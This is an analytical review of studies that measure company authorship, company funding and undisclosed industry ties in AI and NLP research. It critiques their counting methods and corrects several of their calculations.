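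Part of the difference comes from two of Zhao and colleagues' rules, which raise the number of papers counted as written by companies alone. They used only the first institution that each author lists, so an intern who lists Google before her university counts as a Google author. They also ignored government laboratories and non-profits, so a paper by IBM and a national laboratory counts as a company paper.

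Labelling errors in Bosten and Kleinberg's study would lower its share of papers by companies alone. Their pattern for non-companies covers research institutes, so it could label a company laboratory such as the Honda Research Institute as academic and count a company paper as mixed. A false company match on a university paper also adds a mixed paper, because the other authors still count as academics. The true share is probably between the two results.

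How often company staff write together also affects how to interpret the yearly trend. In Bosten and Kleinberg's data, the average ACL paper had 2.2 authors in 2000 and 4.9 in 2024. If teams formed at random, this growth alone could roughly double the share of papers with at least one company author.

However, company staff write with each other much more than chance would predict. In Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026), *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research*, a companion study of the same 17,783 papers, companies made up 19.79% of the affiliations, with about four affiliations per paper. If teams formed at random, about 59% of the papers would have a company author, roughly twice the actual share. Larger teams therefore explain less of the rise than random mixing would imply.

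### Reliance on company models and data

Many papers without a company author still depend on companies' work. A university team might adapt a language model from Google, test it on a dataset from Microsoft and compare its score with the best earlier result, from Meta. This dependence gives companies influence over what the team can study, although it is not an industry tie.

The study that labelled the 100 EMNLP papers also recorded where the models, datasets and best earlier results cited in each paper came from. These came from companies at more than three times the expected rate.

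The size of this multiple depends on the expected rate, which presumably reflects how much of the available research companies produced. For example, if companies supplied 42% of the models and data, their share would be three times the expected rate if they wrote 14% of the literature, but one and a half times if they wrote 28%. The dispute about company authorship therefore also affects how reliance is measured. The raw share of models and datasets that come from companies is easier to interpret.

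Ordinary citations show no such excess. Zhao and colleagues traced 479,923 references from their NLP papers and found that companies made up 18.25% of the affiliations on the cited works, slightly less than the 19.79% on the citing papers. The two results are compatible, because a typical paper cites dozens of earlier works as background but builds on only a few models and datasets, and company work seems to be concentrated among those few. The periods also differ, since the references come from papers published as early as 2000.

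Zhao and colleagues measured a paper's novelty by how unusual its combinations of methods, tools, datasets and metrics were. They found that university papers were more novel overall, but companies had an advantage in datasets.

Relying on a company is riskier when the company can withdraw or restrict what it provides. Abdalla and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that Microsoft licensed exclusively. The public could not use it for almost a year, and could then use it only through an interface that offered some of its functions. Most research laboratories lacked the computing power to build a comparable model, so researchers who depended on GPT-3 could study only what the interface made available.

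All the EMNLP papers in the survey predate ChatGPT's effect on the field, so the result may not describe how much researchers rely on companies now.

### Counts that cover 2025

Bosten and Kleinberg's count ends in 2024, and the newer figures come from other collections of papers. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) gathered the largest, 44,832 preprints posted in arXiv's artificial intelligence category in 2025, and used a language model to sort them by author affiliation. Company authors alone wrote 2,594 of the papers, and company and university authors wrote 7,441 together.

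These 10,035 papers are 22% of the total, but the program could not classify another 16,462. Leaving those out raises the share to 35%, close to Bosten and Kleinberg's figure for NLP in 2024. Depending on how many of the unclassified papers had a company author, the true share could be anywhere from 22% to 59%. The classifications also contain errors. In a test on 100 records, GPT-4o-mini, the model that Maganur and Kejriwal name in their worked example, labeled 87% correctly. They later added a step that used email addresses to classify unclear papers.

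Maganur and Kejriwal also compared the number of joint papers with the number expected if authors mixed at random. Universities and companies worked together significantly less often than expected in all the main subfields, as the affiliation figures for NLP also suggest.

Company authors are much rarer at some regional conferences. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) covers the main papers of a Brazilian conference on intelligent systems. The share of these papers with a company author rose from 3.6% in 2015 to 7.6% in 2025. The bank Itaú Unibanco had the most papers, ahead of IBM, and the oil company Petrobras also contributed. A search for large technology firms would have missed both Brazilian companies.

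*What Limits Us?* (2026) uses company affiliations to compare the limitations that authors report in 7,033 ACL papers from 2021 to 2025. It identifies large companies using the Forbes Global 2000, which includes banks and manufacturers as well as technology firms. Authors reported limits to the scope of their study in 56.6% of papers by large companies alone and 63.6% of papers without a large company. Company studies may have broader scope, or their authors may be less willing to mention such limits, but the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

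Counts based on the Anthology also cover a shrinking part of NLP research. In *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, Jurgens (2026) followed 4,181 established NLP authors and found that the share of their papers at ACL venues fell from roughly 80% before 2020 to 63% in 2025. The share at general machine-learning venues such as NeurIPS rose from 4% in 2015 to 31% in 2025. Among newcomers, 84% of those who started in 2019 published most of their first three NLP papers at ACL venues, compared with 74% of those who started in 2024.

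The Anthology does not include some of the best-known company papers on language models. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper appeared at NeurIPS, as did DeepMind's Chinchilla paper on how to balance a model's size against its training data. If company researchers move to conferences such as NeurIPS faster than university researchers do, the company share in the Anthology will fall even if companies still write the same share of NLP research.

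## Papers that name a company as funder

Between 2018 and 2022, about 10% of the papers at ten leading AI conferences named a company as a funder, according to Gnewuch and Ruas. Company authors were much more common. In NLP, Bosten and Kleinberg found them on 36% of papers in 2022. Some of this gap is real, because a company that already employs an author has little reason to give that author a grant. But funding is also harder to count, because nearly every paper lists its authors' affiliations, while a grant appears only if an author mentions it. A study based on a database also misses the grant if the database hasn't recorded the funder's name.

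### From the acknowledgements to a database

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) has acknowledgements typical of those an extraction program has to process. Three authors had support from the Carl Zeiss Foundation, Open Philanthropy, and Intel and Merck "via the AWASES research center". Two authors had a Google Research Scholar Award. A program that recorded the research centre as the funder would miss Intel and Merck, and one that searched for company names might mistake the Carl Zeiss Foundation for the optics manufacturer it owns.

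In *Linking Global Science Funding to Research Publications*, Dalsgaard, Silva and Ai (2026) found 7.4 million different funder names in Web of Science, a large commercial index of publications. They could match only 1.9 million to a known organisation, though these covered 72% of all mentions. Most of the unmatched names occurred fewer than ten times. Company funders probably go unmatched more often than government ones, because a small number of agencies provide most government funding, while corporate funding is more scattered.

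They also compared database records with the text of up to 250 papers. Web of Science, after their matching, contained 73% of the funders named in the papers, and two other databases contained 64% and 60%. The samples for those two left out papers with no recorded funder, so their true rates may be lower. Only about half of the papers had a complete list of funders in any of the three databases.

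Dalsgaard and colleagues did not test Scopus, the database that Gnewuch and Ruas used, but Scopus also misses some funders. In a small check reported in *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex* (2024), Scopus lacked funders for 6 of 14 papers with funding acknowledgements, though this sample is too small to estimate an error rate. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, used PDFs from two AI conferences because databases lack some articles and omit details of others.

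### How Gnewuch and Ruas identified companies

Gnewuch and Ruas chose two conferences in each of five subfields: AAAI and IJCAI for AI in general, CVPR and ICCV for computer vision, ICLR and ICML for machine learning, ACL and EMNLP for NLP, and SIGIR and WSDM for web search and information retrieval. They collected 78,333 funder names from these conferences' papers and, because companies such as OpenAI often publish elsewhere, from papers up to two citation steps away.

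One person then looked up the 4,206 names that occurred at least ten times and classed a funder as a company if it was neither public nor non-profit. This identified 382 company names, which were reduced to 216 by merging variants such as "Google Cloud" and "Google DeepMind" into "Google". A program searched the remaining names, about 74,000, for close matches to the 216 and found another 2,754. The total of 3,136 therefore counts names, many of which belong to the same company.

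The names checked by hand were only 5% of the total but made up 74% of all mentions of funders. Among the rarer names, a start-up could count as a company only if its name resembled one of the 216. If the reviewer could not find out what a funder was, its papers counted as unfunded. The automatic search could also mistake a non-profit for a company, for example the VW Foundation, which helped pay for the study. The study's title refers to Big Tech, but the count covers for-profit funders of any size.

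### How many papers were company-funded

The share of papers with company funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. From 2018 to 2022 it was 10%, compared with 51% for papers with public or non-profit funding and 39% for papers with no recorded funder. These three groups do not overlap, so a paper with both a company and a public funder presumably counts as company-funded.

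According to the study's abstract, the dataset contains about 49,800 papers from 1998 to 2022. However, the caption of the table that divides the 49,811 papers by type of funding refers to the last five years, and the table's shares match those for 2018 to 2022. The percentages for earlier years are therefore probably based on additional papers, but the study does not report how many.

Better record-keeping may explain part of the long rise. Dalsgaard and colleagues report that the share of new papers in Web of Science with any funding information grew from 5% in 2005 to more than 50% in 2021. If Scopus improved in a similar way, it would have missed more company grants in 1998 than in 2020. Scopus may also be missing some large funders or listing them under many different names. Many AI papers come from the United States and China, but the three most frequent funders in Gnewuch and Ruas's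 collection were the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme and the British and German research agencies.

In NLP, 11% of papers named a company as funder, the highest share of any subfield, followed by machine learning at 10%. NLP accounted for 31% of all company-funded papers and computer vision for 27%, mostly because these subfields were large, with about 28% and 27% of all papers. Web search and information retrieval accounted for 5% of all papers but only 3% of company-funded ones.

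The subfields differ more in the share of papers with no recorded funder, which is 53% in machine learning and 27% in general AI. More machine-learning researchers may work for companies that pay for their research internally, or Scopus may extract acknowledgements less reliably from some proceedings than from others. A lack of funding is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

### How to calculate the overall share

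The formula that Gnewuch and Ruas print for the yearly share would not produce the percentages they report. It divides the number of company-funded papers in each of the five subfields by the total number of papers in that subfield, then adds the results. If every subfield had a share of 10%, the formula would give 50%.

The overall share is the pooled ratio, which adds up the papers before dividing:

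share in year *y* = Σ C(*f*, *y*) ÷ Σ P(*f*, *y*)

Here C(*f*, *y*) is the number of company-funded papers in subfield *f* in year *y*, P(*f*, *y*) is the total number of papers in that subfield and year, and both sums run over all subfields.

Suppose a year has 100 NLP papers and 400 vision papers, and companies funded 20 of each. The subfield shares are 20% and 5%, and the combined share is 40 ÷ 500, or 8%. Adding the subfield shares would wrongly give 25%. Averaging them would give 12.5%, which is too high because it gives the small subfield as much weight as the large one.

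The printed formula for a single subfield has a different problem, because it divides the number of company-funded papers in that subfield by the number of papers in all subfields. In the example, it would give 4% for both NLP and vision.

The mistakes seem to affect only the formulas. In the totals by type of funding, 4,801 of 49,811 papers are company-funded. This pooled ratio of 9.6% agrees with the reported 10%.

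### What the count leaves out

NeurIPS is missing because Gnewuch and Ruas could not match it in their version of Scopus. They replaced it with ICML and made similar substitutions for a vision conference and a web conference. In 2019, 35% of NeurIPS papers had company authors, so its absence is a serious gap in a study of industry's role. However, the share of its papers with company funding could be higher or lower than 10%.

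The 10% also leaves out most papers from companies' own laboratories. If Google employees write a paper without outside money, they have no funder to name, and the paper counts as unfunded. The figure therefore measures money that companies give to other researchers, and the unfunded group includes some of the most expensive research in the field.

Extraction errors lower the figure further. If Scopus finds 60% to 73% of named funders, as the other databases do, then 9.6% in the data would correspond to roughly 13% to 16% in the papers. This correction is rough because some papers name several companies and Scopus's own rate is unknown. But the result is consistent with the 15% to 20% of university papers from 2015 to 2019 that mentioned a company in their acknowledgements. Some of those mentions were only thanks to a colleague.

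No database can show support that authors leave out, such as past fellowships and free computing credits. The CV studies found that more than half of the professors with enough information online had received company money, but most of that money presumably supported work other than their latest paper.

### What companies offer academics now

Many company grants are unrestricted gifts, which a university can use without promising the company any particular result. Google launched its Academic Research Awards in 2024 with gifts of up to $150,000. The first round supported 143 researchers at 87 institutions (Gardner and Grainger, 2024, *Introducing the first Google Academic Research Award winners*). In 2025 Google chose 56 projects led by 84 researchers. The 2026 round covers only quantum computing, and the maximum is usually $100,000, according to the listings site Opportunity Desk (2026).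 In a separate programme for machine learning and computer systems, Google gave $100,000 each to more than 50 assistant professors at 27 American universities.

Amazon's research awards combine cash with credits for its cloud service, AWS. Amazon announced 63 recipients for spring 2025 and another 70, at 49 universities, for the autumn round. The calls for proposals give the size of the awards, which the announcements omit. For research on AI and information security in the autumn round, the average award was to be no more than $80,000 in cash and $40,000 in credits, according to CTTC's *Amazon Research Awards 2025*, a copy of the call. University at Albany's *Amazon Science* lists awards of $50,000 to $80,000 for the spring 2026 round.

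Google's charitable arm, Google.org, gives larger sums. *Google.org Names 12 Awardees For $20 Million AI For Science Fund* (Chowdhry, 2026) reports an average of nearly $1.7 million per recipient, though the recipients include start-ups and non-profits as well as academic teams. Studies differ on whether they count such grants as company funding or philanthropy.

The companies influence this research mainly when they choose what to support. In its *Application Companion*, a guide for applicants to the 2026 round, Google asks for proposals that match its current interests. Once Google has awarded an unrestricted gift, however, the researcher has no legal obligation to share data or code as planned, and presumably none to name the company in later papers.

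### A newer count that includes 2025

In *Open Science, Closed Models*, Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026) studied the funding of 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025 that cite at least one of 590 AI models. About 80% of the papers are in computer science, and the rest come from fields such as biology and medicine. They had a language model, GPT-5.1, read the papers' funding sections and acknowledgements instead of relying on a database's list of funders. They chose GPT-5.1 after comparing 11 models on 96 papers they had labelled by hand.

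| Funders named in the paper | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Public only | 36.8% |
| Public and private | 12.2% |
| Private only | 2.6% |
| None identified | 48.3% |

Private funders appear on 14.8% of the papers, but this figure includes charitable foundations, so the share with an identified company funder must be lower. The result is broadly consistent with the 10% from the conferences, although the two studies cover different papers. More than four-fifths of the papers with a private funder also had public funding, so "company-funded" does not necessarily mean that a company paid for the whole study.

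After 2022, the share of papers with only private funding fell in five of the seven largest fields. This share leaves out joint funding and includes funding from foundations, so the fall does not show that companies are giving less. The share of papers with no identified funder is also uncertain, since 44% of papers had no funding section or acknowledgements.

Only 940 papers mentioned cloud or model credits from a company. These papers were 3.8 percentage points less likely to use a model that anyone can download, after adjustment for the source of funding, field and year. Some difference is to be expected, because researchers can spend OpenAI credits only on OpenAI's models. The difference was only 1.1 points, and not statistically significant, among papers with complete data on authors' countries. Trišović and Sivaloganathan state in their acknowledgements that they had funding from Microsoft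 and used OpenAI credits themselves.

### Citations to company-funded papers

Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. These percentages are misleading, because "highly cited" means something different in each group.

| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h-index | h-index as a share of papers |
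|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 | 12% |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 | 4% |
| None recorded | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 | 2% |

A group's h-index is the largest number h for which h of its papers have at least h citations each. The reported percentages are each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. A company-funded paper therefore needed about 570 citations to count as highly cited, a publicly funded paper 893, and an unfunded paper 380.

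The measure also tends to be lower for larger groups. Four papers with 9, 4, 2 and 1 citations have an h-index of 2, or 50% of the group. Combining five such groups gives 20 papers with an h-index of 5, or 25%, even though the typical paper is cited just as often. There were about five times as many publicly funded papers as company-funded ones. If the number of papers with at least *c* citations is inversely proportional to the square of *c*, a rough rule for highly cited work, that difference in size would by itself reduce 12% to about 4%.

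The medians are a better comparison, and the median is still higher for company-funded papers, at 86 citations compared with 44. But this comparison does not adjust for a paper's year, conference or topic. Gnewuch and Ruas also report a correlation of 0.133 between type of funding and citations, and conclude that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation. The share of variation is the square of the correlation, so the correct figure is 1.8%.

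The Citation Preference Ratio compares the citations a group of papers receives from AI papers with the number it would receive if citations were proportional to the group's size. If company-funded papers were 10% of the literature and received 12% of the citations, their ratio would be 1.2. The actual ratio for company-funded papers had risen above 1 by 2021. Unfunded papers had a higher ratio until 2022, even though they have the fewest citations in the table. The ratio probably includes citations to older work outside the ten conferences, much of which has no funding data.

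There is only weak evidence that company-funded papers mostly cite one another. The share of their citations that went to other company-funded papers was only 2 percentage points above the average for the three groups. Publicly funded and unfunded papers favoured their own groups by more. Company-funded work also became more popular outside its own group. From 2018 to 2022, its share of references grew by 41% in company-funded papers and by 44% in papers with other funding.

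Company-funded papers also cited slightly newer work. The average age of their references was 4.79 years, compared with 4.92 for papers with other funding, a difference of about seven weeks. For unfunded papers, the study gives 5.03 years in one place and 5.08 in another. Differences this small could easily come from differences in the groups' mix of topics.

### Whether the money brings the citations

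A grant may let a laboratory run larger experiments, which may attract more citations. But companies may also pick researchers who are already widely cited, as they do when hiring. Google, for example, tells applicants that it looks for "a strong track record in research". Gnewuch and Ruas do not compare the same researchers with and without company money, so they cannot separate the two explanations.

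Yue (2023), in *I, Google*, made such a comparison for employment. At top AI conferences, papers with company involvement averaged 115 citations, compared with 38 for other papers. Yue then looked at 3,965 researchers who worked for a university and a company at the same time, and compared the papers each wrote with their company team to those they wrote with their university team. The same researcher's company papers had only 12% to 44% more citations, after adjusting for field. Most of the original gap came from companies employing stronger researchers.

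The remaining difference was larger for companies that published more research, which fits the idea that company resources help. It was also largest among the most-cited papers. Company involvement also shifted the researchers' topics toward NLP and engineering and away from problems in medicine, biochemistry and physics.

These results may not apply to grants. A researcher inside a company can use its private data, engineers and computing clusters, while a professor with a $100,000 gift mostly gets money. The effect of a grant on citations could therefore be smaller than 12% to 44%, and its effect on what the professor studies could also be smaller.

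## Whether company authorship has fallen since 2020

Company authorship at AI conferences rose steeply in the 2010s, but at five of the leading conferences the share of papers with a company author seems to have peaked between 2018 and 2021 and fallen since. Among arXiv preprints, the share has stayed at roughly a third since 2021. Bosten and Kleinberg's figures for NLP also levelled off after 2022.

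Companies can publish more AI papers every year even as their share falls, because the total number of AI papers has grown so fast.

### Five conferences from 2014 to 2024

The main evidence for a fall comes from *The embrace of open science* by Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026). They studied 56,800 papers from AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS to find out whether AI researchers now describe their experiments well enough for others to repeat them. To compare companies with universities on this, they used Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify, from the text of each paper, whether any author worked for a company.

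Coakley and colleagues report "a notable decline since the peak between 2018 and 2021" in the share of company-affiliated papers among the 52,328 that contain experiments. They show the yearly shares only in a graph, so the size of the fall is uncertain. But they published the model's answers for every paper, so other researchers could calculate it.

To test the model, they labelled 160 randomly chosen papers by hand, and the model's labels matched theirs on 95.6%. Their other accuracy figures imply that 68 of the 160 papers had a company author, and that the model found 66 of these and wrongly counted 5 academic papers as company papers. The true share over the whole period was therefore roughly 42.5% (95% confidence interval 35% to 50%). This is higher than the 30% and 35% that Ahmed and Wahed found at ICML and NeurIPS in 2019, perhaps because their lists of firms missed some companies.

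The model's mistakes are unlikely to have produced the fall. With these error rates, a true drop of 10 percentage points would appear as a drop of about 9. Errors could create a false decline only if the error rates changed over time. The model did about equally well on 400 older papers from 2013 to 2016, with an average accuracy of 97.4%.

A change in the mix of conferences probably doesn't explain the fall either. AAAI and IJCAI shrank from 46% of the papers in 2018 to 26% in 2024, while the three machine-learning conferences grew. Company authors seem to be more common at the machine-learning conferences, so this change should have raised company authorship overall. However, the study leaves out the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track and the conference on AI applications held alongside AAAI. If company researchers increasingly publish in those venues, the true fall is smaller.

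### AAAI and IJCAI up to 2023

Using a different method, Yamauchi and Katsurai found a similar peak at two of the same conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. They matched the affiliations in 20,549 papers published between 2010 and 2023 to a registry that sorts research institutions by type. For names without a good match, they compared the results of three automatic methods, and people looked up the institution when these disagreed.

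One study counted only mixed papers and found 1,919 (9.3%). Their share was flat until 2017, rose until 2020 or 2021, and then fell. Gnewuch and Ruas found that named company funding declined slightly at about the same time.

The 9.3% is probably too low. In the older set of 400 hand-labelled papers, also from AAAI and IJCAI, 58 (14.5%) were mixed, even though the set predates the boom. Yamauchi and Katsurai acknowledge that their extraction program sometimes drops affiliations, and a mixed paper goes uncounted if it loses either the company or the university. But if the program missed a similar proportion every year, the rise and fall would still be real.

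By Coakley and colleagues' count, AAAI and IJCAI together published 2,240 papers in 2021 and 2,217 in 2023. Because the total barely changed, the falling share of joint papers means that companies and universities published fewer papers together at these conferences. They may have sent their joint work to other conferences, since ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS together grew from 4,376 papers to 6,619 over the same two years.

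A few companies also had a large influence on the trend. Microsoft's Beijing research lab and Alibaba each had more than 500 mixed papers. A policy change at either could have noticeably moved the total without any general change in industry.

### Preprints up to 2025

The arXiv figures run to the end of 2025. In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) used the same language-model method to classify preprints from 2021 to 2024 and from 2025. They could not classify 28% to 37% of each year's papers, so the table gives two versions of the share, both calculated from their counts.

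| Year | Preprints | Identified as having a company author | Share of classified papers | Estimated share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12,519 | 3,257 | 38% | 36% |
| 2022 | 14,804 | 4,008 | 39% | 35% |
| 2023 | 21,847 | 5,842 | 37% | 32% |
| 2024 | 33,061 | 8,314 | 36% | 35% |
| 2025 | 44,832 | 10,035 | 35% | 36% |

The first version leaves out the unclassified papers and shows a slow decline in company authorship. For the second, Maganur and Kejriwal looked up 50 unclassified papers from each year and assumed that the rest had the same mix of affiliations. In this version, company authorship falls until 2023 and then recovers.

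The recovery could easily be due to chance. Among the 50 papers they looked up, 18% had a company author in the 2023 sample and 38% in the 2025 sample. With samples this small, the 36% for 2025 has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The data for late 2025 are also incomplete. In December, the program identified only 12 of more than 3,000 papers as mixed, or under 0.4%, when the usual rate is 15% to 25%.

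Together, the two versions suggest that companies' share of papers stayed about level. However, the average preprint had 4.4 authors in 2021 and 5.5 in 2025, so companies' share of authors could have fallen even if their share of papers did not.

The number of preprints with an identified company author tripled in four years, from 3,257 to 10,035, and the estimates that include unclassified papers show an even larger increase. The series begins in 2021, so it can't show whether company authorship on arXiv was higher during the conference peak.

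### Differences between subfields

A decline in AI as a whole could also hide increases in some subfields. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, compared five subfields using 106,622 papers from 13 conferences between 2000 and 2024. They searched author affiliations for 171 keywords, including company names and words such as "inc" and "tech", and grouped the results into five-year periods.

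| Subfield | Conferences | Share of papers with a company author |
|---|---|---|
| Web search and information retrieval | SIGIR, WWW | 40–60% throughout, with a peak of 55% in 2010–2014 |
| Computer vision | CVPR, ECCV, ICCV | Rose quickly in 2020–2024 |
| NLP | ACL, EMNLP, NAACL | Rose slightly in 2020–2024 |
| General AI | AAAI, IJCAI | About 25% |
| Machine learning | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS | Fell to 11% in 2020–2024 |

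The steep fall to 11% for machine learning is probably wrong. Li and colleagues started from papers with a DOI, a permanent identifier that many papers at these conferences seem to lack. They have 23,135 machine-learning papers for 25 years, while Coakley and colleagues collected 37,029 from the same three conferences for just the last 11 of those years. The share of international author pairs in machine learning also dropped to 5% in 2020–2024, far below the other subfields. Missing affiliation data would explain both drops, because a program cannot identify a company or a foreign university that isn't in the record.

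Li and colleagues suggest instead that companies set up their own research teams and collaborated less with universities. That could not explain the drop, because Li and colleagues counted every paper with a company author as industry collaboration, even if all its authors worked for the same company.

The other figures also need caution, because the keyword "tech" matches Georgia Tech and Virginia Tech, which are universities. The study may also have switched its paper counts for NLP and web search. It lists 7,280 papers for the three NLP conferences and 23,025 for the two on web search, but Zhao and colleagues found 17,783 papers at the same NLP conferences up to 2022. The increases in vision and NLP are plausible, but a five-year average for 2020–2024 could rise even if the yearly share peaked in 2021 or 2022.

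A fall at the leading conferences need not extend to smaller ones. At the Brazilian conference BRACIS, the share of papers with a company author roughly doubled between 2015 and 2025. The numbers are small, since the conference published an average of 97 papers a year. Itaú Unibanco had 13 papers over the whole period, and the language-model company Maritaca AI had 6. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* lists Maritaca AI as an affiliation for all ten of its authors.

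### How company papers can double while their share falls

In an invented example, a conference published 1,000 papers in 2020, of which 400 had a company author, and 2,500 papers in 2024, of which 800 had one.

| | 2020 | 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a company author | 400 | 800 | 2 times |
| Purely academic papers | 600 | 1,700 | 2.8 times |
| All papers | 1,000 | 2,500 | 2.5 times |
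| Company share | 40% | 32% | |

The number of company papers doubled, but their share fell from 40% to 32% because the total number of papers at the conference grew 2.5-fold. The new share equals the old share multiplied by the growth factor for company papers and divided by the growth factor for all papers, which here gives 40% × 2 ÷ 2.5 = 32%.

Coakley and colleagues write that the number of industry papers has declined since the peak, but their graph shows percentages. The five conferences published 6,616 papers in 2021 and 12,026 in 2024, an increase of 82%. For the number of company papers to fall over that period, their share would have had to drop by almost half, for example from 45% to below 25%. For the number to fall below what it was in 2018, when the conferences published only 3,620 papers, the share would have had to drop by about 70%. Such steep falls are possible, but the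 number of company papers more likely kept growing.

### Why the share may have fallen

When the company share falls while the total number of papers grows, academic papers must have increased faster than company papers, so their faster growth doesn't explain why the share fell. Among classified arXiv preprints, purely academic ones grew 3.5 times between 2021 and 2025, and those with a company author grew 3.1 times. If we include estimates for unclassified preprints, both groups grew at about the same rate.

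Companies may also have become more reluctant to publish. Coakley and colleagues suggest that as AI research became more profitable, companies may have held back the work closest to their products. The decline in mixed papers at AAAI and IJCAI is consistent with this. Akcigit and colleagues' finding that researchers published less after moving to industry is also consistent with it, but their records end in 2021, so they can't show whether companies have become more secretive since then.

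Companies of all kinds together posted three times as many papers on arXiv in 2025 as in 2021, which is evidence against a general retreat from publishing. A few leading laboratories could still have retreated. If OpenAI and Google published half as much while hundreds of banks, start-ups and manufacturers began to publish, the total could still rise. To test this, researchers would need yearly counts for each company, ideally with the number of researchers it employs.

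Companies may also be publishing as much as before but sending less of it to peer-reviewed conferences. Meta's report on LLaMA, for example, did not appear at one. If this were common, the company share would fall at conferences but not on arXiv, which is roughly what the two sets of figures show. The comparison is weak, though, because the arXiv collection covers a different range of topics and includes many papers that later appear at conferences. A better test would be to follow each year's preprints and check whether company preprints have become less likely than university preprints to reach a conference.

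All these counts omit technical reports that companies post only on their own websites. If companies have moved much of their work there, industry's share of AI research is higher than any of the studies suggest. Of the three explanations, this one has the least evidence for or against it, because the researchers did not try to count such reports.

The explanations can also all be true at once. A company might keep its most valuable methods secret, describe its main models in reports on its website, and submit more papers than before to conferences that are growing even faster.

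### How well company papers describe their methods

If companies publish more selectively, the papers they do publish may differ from those of universities. Coakley and colleagues checked whether each paper had seven things that help others repeat an experiment:

- the program code;
- a public dataset;
- the division of the data into parts for training and testing;
- a step-by-step outline of the algorithm;
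- the hardware;
- the versions of the software;
- the settings of the experiment.

For each of these items, they compared the percentages of company-affiliated and academic papers that had it, at each conference in each year. Company-affiliated papers had the higher percentage in 200 of the 378 comparisons and academic papers in 177, with one tie. Over the whole period, a difference this small could be due to chance. But academic papers were usually ahead until 2017, and company-affiliated papers have usually been ahead since 2018.

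The early academic lead also appears in an older study of AAAI and IJCAI papers, Gundersen's *Standing on the Feet of Giants* (2019). In that study, academic papers scored higher on 15 of 16 items, although only three of the differences were statistically significant. Coakley and colleagues applied their own method to papers from AAAI 2014 and 2016 and IJCAI 2016 and found that most of the gaps were small. For example, 10.9% of academic papers and 9.9% of company-affiliated ones shared their code.

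Counting which group was ahead gives a lead of a tenth of a percentage point the same weight as a lead of twenty points. It also hides differences between the items. Even after 2018, academic papers were somewhat more likely to share their code in most comparisons, while company-affiliated papers did better mainly on public datasets and on explaining how they had divided the data. Company-affiliated papers therefore describe their experiments at least as fully as academic papers do.

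Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies now submit mostly work they are willing to share and withhold the rest. The timing doesn't fit this very well, because company-affiliated papers took the lead in 2018, when their share was reaching its peak. Companies withholding work after that cannot have caused the change.

University co-authors may be part of the reason, since earlier counts found that most papers with a company author also had a university author. Yamauchi and Katsurai found that academics led most mixed papers at AAAI and IJCAI, and that the content of these papers did not differ significantly from that of other papers. How a typical company-affiliated paper documents its methods may therefore reflect a university group's habits more than the company's policy.

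## Undisclosed ties in social media research

The study that comes closest to measuring undisclosed ties in technology research was posted in January 2026 and covers papers about social media. Those papers appeared in general science journals, not at computer science conferences, so the study's percentages don't describe AI or NLP research. *It’s now official, tech is the new tobacco* (O'Connor, 2026), written by one of the researchers, presents the study as a follow-up to the 2025 essay by Bak-Coleman and colleagues.

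Most earlier counts measured either the ties visible in papers or the ties listed on CVs. This one compared the ties authors disclosed in a paper with those they could have disclosed there.

### How the researchers found the ties

The researchers collected 295 articles by 1,210 authors and searched public data for the authors' ties to four social media companies. They counted funding, employment and joint publications as ties, and checked each one by hand. They left out unpublished collaborations because public records don't show them.

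The team set a separate look-back period for each journal and counted only ties that fell within it. Springer, in its policy *Competing Interests*, asks authors to report interests from the three years before they began the work. An author who started a project in 2021 would have to report a Meta grant from 2019, but usually not one from 2015. Authors rarely state in their papers when they began the work, so an outside investigator has to estimate the date.

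In the 2020 version of its *Editorial & Journal Policies*, PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, told authors to disclose "any association" that others could reasonably see as a competing interest, and set no time limit. The policies included a 48-month period for reviewers who had collaborated with the authors. Choosing a fixed look-back period for PNAS authors therefore involves some judgement.

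The search could not detect unrestricted gifts, shares, board seats, consulting, or jobs that led to no publications, so the researchers call their results a conservative lower bound. The results could still be too high if some of the ties they counted did not need disclosing. Other researchers can't easily check this because the team withheld its data to protect the people in it.

### What the papers disclosed

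The numbers of papers in this table are calculated from the percentages.

| Result | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authors declared a competing interest | About 38 of 295 | 13% |
| The paper showed any industry tie | About 59 of 295 | 20% |
| At least one author had a disclosable tie | About 145 of 295 | 49% |
| Authors declared no competing interests but had a disclosable tie | About 95 of 227 | 42% |

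If all the visible ties were also disclosable, about 41% of the papers with a tie (59 of 145) showed one. A paper that mentioned only one of its authors' three ties would still count as showing a tie, so authors probably disclosed a smaller share of their individual ties.

In medicine, between 15% and about 42% of authors with relevant payments did not disclose all of them. The 59% figure is higher, but it is a share of papers rather than authors, and it includes joint publications, which the medical studies did not count.

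In the roughly 95 papers in the last row of the table, the authors stated that they had no competing interests, rather than just leaving their ties unmentioned. Only about 86 papers had a tie that was not visible anywhere, so at least nine of the 95 must have shown a tie elsewhere, such as in the acknowledgements, like the papers that Bak-Coleman and colleagues mention in their essay.

### A small group of authors

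Half of the papers had an author with a tie, but the share of authors with ties could be much smaller. If every paper had four authors and 15% to 16% of authors had ties, spread at random, about 49% of papers would have at least one author with a tie. The researchers found that the ties belonged to a small group of scientists with long-lasting relationships with the companies. These scientists published disproportionately in leading journals, so an even smaller share of authors could account for the result.

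This concentration also makes the percentages less stable than one would expect from a sample of 295 papers. If a few prolific authors started listing their company funding, the disclosure rate for the whole field could rise noticeably. The 49% also does not imply that a typical social media researcher works with industry.

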